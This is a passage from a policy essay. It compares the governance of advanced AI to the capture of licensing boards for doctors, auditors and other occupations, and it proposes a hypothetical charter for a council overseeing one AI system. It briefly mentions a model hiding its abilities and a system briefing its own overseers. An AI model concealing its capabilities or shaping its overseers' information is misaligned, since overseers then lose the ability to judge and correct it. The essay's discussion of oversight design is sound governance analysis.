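The government has a better case for this restriction than for most restrictions on research. If the details became public before banks and hospitals had changed their encryption, criminals might use them. The case also lasts only roughly until organizations adopt the new standards, which do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, though many other organizations will take longer.

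A rule requiring security clearances would be harder to justify. It would work as a license that tests loyalty and nationality more than competence. The best person to check a result might be a foreign mathematician who could never qualify. The rule could also leave experts as easy to intimidate as the professionals whom German states supervised.

The officials who appointed the experts in this scenario could dismiss them, but the public would have more trouble removing them. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and he compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". Voters can replace a government, but they cannot hold it responsible for a bad decision they never hear about, and the next government would depend on the same agency for advice.

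### What closure would look like

Each step toward closure may have an innocent explanation, so it helps to decide in advance what to watch for. These signs are inferences from the older professions and from the three scenarios:

- Job advertisements, government contracts or draft laws start to require experience with unreleased models, which applicants can get only from a company or from people who already have it.
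- The same small group approves newcomers year after year. Outsiders can follow this by recording who sits on the relevant boards, who funds them and where they worked before.
- Evaluators stop disagreeing publicly with the companies and with each other. This could mean that the systems have become safer, so it is more worrying if access agreements become stricter at the same time.
- An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding loses access, and a friendlier one takes over.
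- Officials or boards reject people or models without giving reasons.
- A company or board changes its definition of failure after a system has met the old one.
- Official documents use "safety" for a narrower range of harms, so that fewer people seem qualified to comment.
- An emergency restriction outlasts the emergency. If most encryption has moved to the new standards and cryptographers still need clearances, the government will need a new reason for them.

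The most informative sign may be whether outsiders ever get the experts' decisions overturned. Even very good experts will sometimes be wrong when a court, a journalist or a rival researcher is right. If outsiders haven't got a single decision overturned in years, it is more likely that they have no way to challenge the experts than that the experts have made no mistakes.

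## Which ways of opening a profession would work for the controllers of advanced AI?

Outsiders who opened older professions usually had one or more of four advantages. An authority had power over the profession, as Congress had over auditors. A rival could already do the work, as nurse practitioners could. Lay people could see the results, such as the deaths of babies at Bristol. And the victims or their families could come forward and organize, as the Bristol parents did.

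These conditions are inferred from cases in which outsiders mostly had some success, so the cases don't show how often outsiders had the same advantages and failed. Not every success needed all four conditions. Nurse practitioners won independence without a scandal, while California's osteopaths could do doctors' work but joined the doctors instead.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

A government has power over the AI companies on its territory. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two models on US orders. But people in other countries face the same dangers and have no such power. A government that came to depend on an AI system for its defense might also hesitate to dismiss the people who run it. If the government itself controlled the system, only voters, courts and legislators could remove the controllers, and they would all know less about the system than the controllers did.

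Rival companies exist, but they are an odd remedy for dangerous AI, because a second company with an equally powerful system adds a second danger. An independent expert who can examine the system and say whether its controllers have told the truth would help outsiders more. Some of the field's few hundred technical researchers could do this, but most of them have no access to unreleased models.

The other two conditions are mostly missing. Lay people can't tell whether a system has avoided disaster because it is safe or by luck, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to form an association. People unfairly rejected by a hiring tool can organize, and they might win disclosure rules that also help with larger dangers, but they have little reason to prioritize those dangers.

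### Why a disaster is a poor trigger

British doctors and American auditors lost control of their own regulation after scandals. In AI, the scandal could be a failure that nobody can reverse. A smaller failure might come first and serve as a warning, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on that.

A scandal can also close a profession. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and became the only state without such a license. State reviewers repeatedly advised against restoring it. Then authorities found more than 190 decomposing bodies at a funeral home in Penrose and mishandled remains at funeral homes in two other places. A license becomes compulsory again in January 2027 (The Colorado Sun, *Can funeral directors operate without licenses in Colorado*, 2025). The new law also covers embalmers, cremationists and two other occupations (Colorado General Assembly, *Regulate Mortuary Science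 Occupations*, 2024).

The legislature may well have been right, but the same response to an AI disaster could close the field to everyone except the existing experts. Safeguards for AI therefore need to take effect before a disaster, either on a fixed schedule or in response to small, provable breaches.

### Do lay members make a difference?

A common remedy for a closed profession is to put outsiders on its governing body. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) followed 65 American medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that increasing the share of lay members had no significant effect on how often a board disciplined doctors. However, no board had a lay majority, and on most, lay members held between 10 and 30 percent of the seats. The study therefore tested adding a few outsiders to a board that doctors still controlled.

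Legal powers and staff mattered more. Boards that could decide cases without consulting the rest of the state government took about 1.7 more disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, an increase of almost a quarter over the average. Boards with more staff also acted more often. The finding about independent boards suggests that a regulator needs some protection from politicians as well as from the profession, which is a reason to doubt that closer political supervision would help.

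Britain has gone further than adding a few lay seats. Its disciplinary panels for doctors usually consist of a lawyer, a lay person and a doctor, all trained and paid for the work. In 2019 and 2020, 88 percent of the cases they decided against doctors ended in suspension or removal from the register. In Tennessee, where doctors dominate the medical board, 56 percent of cases over five years ended in a comparably severe penalty. The comparison is rough, because less serious British cases never reach a panel, and Tennessee penalized a larger share of its doctors. British panels also follow detailed published guidance, which may matter as much as who sits on them.

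Lay members probably help most when a decision depends on how seriously to take a harm. *Public Members*, an article on American medical boards, describes a Virginia case in which patients had not received all their pain medication. The doctors on the board at first didn't think the mistake was terrible, while the lay members imagined being the patient and were appalled. In 2001 Virginia increased its lay seats from 2 of 17 to 4 of 18. On a body that controlled AI, lay members could help judge which risks are acceptable, but they would be little help in deciding whether a model was hiding its abilities.

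ARPL, a coalition of professional associations, makes a related objection. It argues that boards would miss important details if experts' seats went to the public. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that more than half of the public members had no measurable medical background. The objection has some merit, but a board can hire experts or call them as witnesses without letting them vote.

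### How boards get around their own rules

A lay majority required by law can also fail to exist in practice. For *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth read the minutes of more than 80 licensing boards and found that lay seats were disproportionately vacant. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters left one vacant for five years. New Jersey's court reporting board should have had no professional majority, but vacancies and absences gave it one at every meeting from 2014 on. Arkansas let an outsider sit on its acupuncture board but not vote. By law, engineers were not a majority on the Texas engineering board, which once licensed software engineers, but the board gave licensing to a committee made up only of engineers.

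Fixed terms have the same weakness. Rhode Island barred members of its hearing aid board from serving more than two full terms in a row, yet the same four people had sat on it since 2006. The Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* reports that boards in the state often broke the law requiring public members. Someone outside a board has to check that it follows the rules.

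Professional associations can influence a licensing board by choosing the candidates for it. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a study by a group that campaigns against licensing, points out that the public has little or no way to learn how a private association drew up its list of nominees. Separating the association from the licensing body, as England did for lawyers, therefore has to include keeping the association out of nominations. The AI safety field has no dominant association, so the same rule would have to apply to the companies, donors and evaluators that employ and fund people in the field.

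Some evidence links the capture of licensing boards to longer licensing requirements. The *Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020), from CSEL, a center at Arizona State University, found that meeting the requirements for a license took 50 days longer than the national average in the eight states where cosmetologists controlled the board most strongly. Only Arizona, Arkansas and California had boards with a public majority. CSEL calls the evidence preliminary, and capture may not cause the delay, because lawmakers who favor regulation might create both strict rules and boards full of practitioners.

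### Expiry unless renewed

A sunset law abolishes a board or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to the Mercatus Center, Colorado was the first state to use one, in 1976. The National Conference of State Legislatures reports that by the 1980s, 36 states had passed laws to review boards this way or to review proposals for new ones, but that from 1990 some began replacing their sunset laws with broader evaluations.

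Efforts to end occupational licensing have rarely succeeded. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, and courts had ended at least two of those licenses. Reviewers usually recommended keeping licenses, and legislators usually ignored recommendations to end them. Maryland's reviewers advised ending the license for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012, and Hawaii's recommended deregulating barbers at least three times. About half the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took up so much of legislators' time.

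The pace then increased. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons, 2021) counts 35 cases of de-licensing between 2015 and 2020. More than half came from one Rhode Island budget act, which ended licensing for kickboxers, beer-line cleaners and others. In 2020 Idaho abolished its license for cemeterians, who look after the history and preservation of cemeteries. The state had created a board for them in 1989 but had never appointed anyone to it or issued a license. Most of the occupations in the count were too small or obscure to resist much.

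The economist William White, cited by Thornton and Timmons, explains why practitioners fight harder to keep a licensing requirement than they did to get it. A new requirement usually exempts people already in the occupation, so their incomes rise only slowly, as fewer newcomers enter. When the requirement ends, newcomers arrive at once and incomes fall. People who controlled an advanced AI system would have even more to lose.

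Refusing a license at the start seems to be easier than removing it later. The Institute for Justice, which also campaigns against licensing, examined nearly 500 "sunrise" reviews, in which officials study a proposed license before the legislature acts. About 80 percent of the reviews declined to recommend the license. Those proposals may simply have been weaker than the ones that had already become law, but it still makes sense to set limits on a body controlling AI before anybody holds a seat on it.

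A further problem with expiry is that legislators would always renew the only body controlling a dangerous AI system, because the system might have no controller if the body lapsed. By contrast, people could still hire a forester if Maryland's forestry board lapsed. An expiry rule works for AI only if the system can safely stop or fall back to limited use.

### Examiners, accreditors and opponents

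A state examination would take control of entry away from AI experts, but officials could misuse it, as they did in Germany. The state would also need people to write the questions and mark the answers. If it borrowed them from AI companies, the companies would still set the standard.

Competing accreditors would prevent a single group from deciding who is competent. American osteopathic schools have their own accreditor, so the AMA could not limit the number of students they admitted. But AI companies might shop for the most lenient accreditor, as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A public office should therefore assign an accreditor to each company.

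Governments could pay opposing experts to find fault with the controllers' work. Many American states already pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies that ask for higher prices. The opposing experts would need the same access to the AI system as the controllers' own staff. They would be biased towards finding problems, because they look useful only when they find some, but the controllers' staff have the opposite bias, and a tribunal could hear both sides.

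### What a right to publish adds

Evaluators have already shown why publication matters. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain and called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without METR's account, outsiders could not have known that the two versions differed.

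Evaluators can also make changes to their findings visible. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the company's report, with an appendix on how the two differed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether a redaction matters, though they have to trust METR.

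An evaluator's right to publish findings doesn't give anyone the power to act on them. The right is also easy to lose if it exists only in a contract, because the company can decline to renew. A law could guarantee the right and require the company to keep admitting evaluators after an unwelcome report.

### A charter for one AI system

Suppose a country has put one advanced AI system under a council of nine. The following charter is hypothetical and combines the safeguards above.

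| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | Five lay members and four experts, each for a single six-year term. Three leave every two years. |
| Who appoints them? | A committee of the legislature with equal numbers from the government and the opposition. No company, donor or professional body may nominate anyone. |
| Who examines the system? | A public testing office, and an opposing team that the legislature pays to look for faults. Both may publish their conclusions. |
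| Who may dismiss the council? | The legislature may replace all nine by majority vote, without proving a fault. |
| Who may dismiss one member? | A tribunal of a judge, a lay person and an outside expert. |
| On what evidence? | Proof that the member hid a test result, obstructed an examiner, exceeded the council's powers or concealed a conflict of interest. |
| When do the council's powers end? | Every four years, unless the legislature renews them. If they lapse, the system may continue only with uses that both examiners have approved. |

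British law bars anyone who has ever been a registered doctor from the lay seats on the General Medical Council. The charter would similarly bar anyone who had worked for an AI company or an evaluator. If one lay seat was vacant and another lay member was absent, the four experts would outnumber the three remaining lay members. The charter would therefore remove one expert vote for each missing lay member, leaving three lay votes against two expert votes.

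Suppose the council approves a new use of the system and says its tests found no danger. The opposing team then gets the system to explain how to make a weapon, and the testing office repeats the result. The tribunal asks only whether any council member knew of a similar result and concealed it, so it doesn't have to decide how dangerous the system is overall. It can dismiss a member who did this. If the council honestly missed the problem, the tribunal can do nothing, but the legislature may still decide it wants a better council.

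The rule on replacing the whole council is meant to answer the argument that only experts can find that experts have failed, because it requires no such finding. But a government could use the rule to dismiss an honest council and gain control of the system. Replacements therefore need votes from the opposition, and the system would stay in limited use until the committee agreed on them. That delay could harm the country if it relied on the system.

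### How experts could still capture the council

Experts could capture this council without breaking any rules. Lay members would get most of their information from staff, who would decide which problems to mention and how alarming to make them sound. Staff might also use the AI system to write the briefings, and the council would then be relying on the system it was supposed to control.

The examiners might come from the same small circle as the council's experts. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. AI researchers often share homes and employers, so enforcing that rule strictly could disqualify many of the best candidates, but relaxing it would leave people examining their friends. Examiners on short contracts might also go easy on a future employer.

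The council could redefine failure after a bad test, or classify the result as too dangerous to discuss. Renewing the council's powers could become routine if the approved uses were so narrow that letting those powers lapse would disrupt hospitals or the army. The examiners would then face pressure to approve more uses, which would make a lapse less disruptive but also less safe.

A dismissed council might also refuse to go. The law could end the members' authority, but they would still control the system if they held its passwords. Someone else, such as the data center's operator, would have to be able to lock them out, and would then need oversight too.

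### Would openness spread dangerous knowledge?

The main objection to a charter like this is that every additional person who understands a dangerous system might leak what they know, and the charter would add lay members, opposing experts and legislators.

People can appoint and dismiss experts without learning hazardous details. Voters can remove a president without knowing the codes that launch nuclear weapons. Under the charter, only the two examining teams and a few council staff would see a working method of misuse. The legislature would need to know even less than the tribunal, which would hear that the system had failed a specified test, that both teams had reproduced the failure, and that the council had received the result on a certain date.

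The reasons for secrecy should also be kept separate. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep a method from almost everyone. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to bind examiners to confidentiality, but a weak reason to hide from the public that a council broke its rules. If the council decided which reason applied, it could claim that merely embarrassing information was dangerous, so the charter should give that decision to a judge with access to both examining teams.

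This reply works only up to a point, because the people who dismiss the council still need someone they trust to tell them what happened. A tribunal can check dates and signatures, but it can't tell by itself whether a test was fair or whether two examiners reproduced a real failure. Repeatable tests help, but the people who repeat them have to be qualified. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told reporters, in comments about METR's work at Anthropic, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

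Adding a second team of examiners helps less if both teams think alike. Suppose each team has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious failure. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. But if the second team misses 80 percent of the failures the first misses, because they trained together and use the same methods, both miss it 16 percent of the time. Recruiting examiners from other fields and countries would reduce this overlap, but each of them would also have to see the dangerous details.
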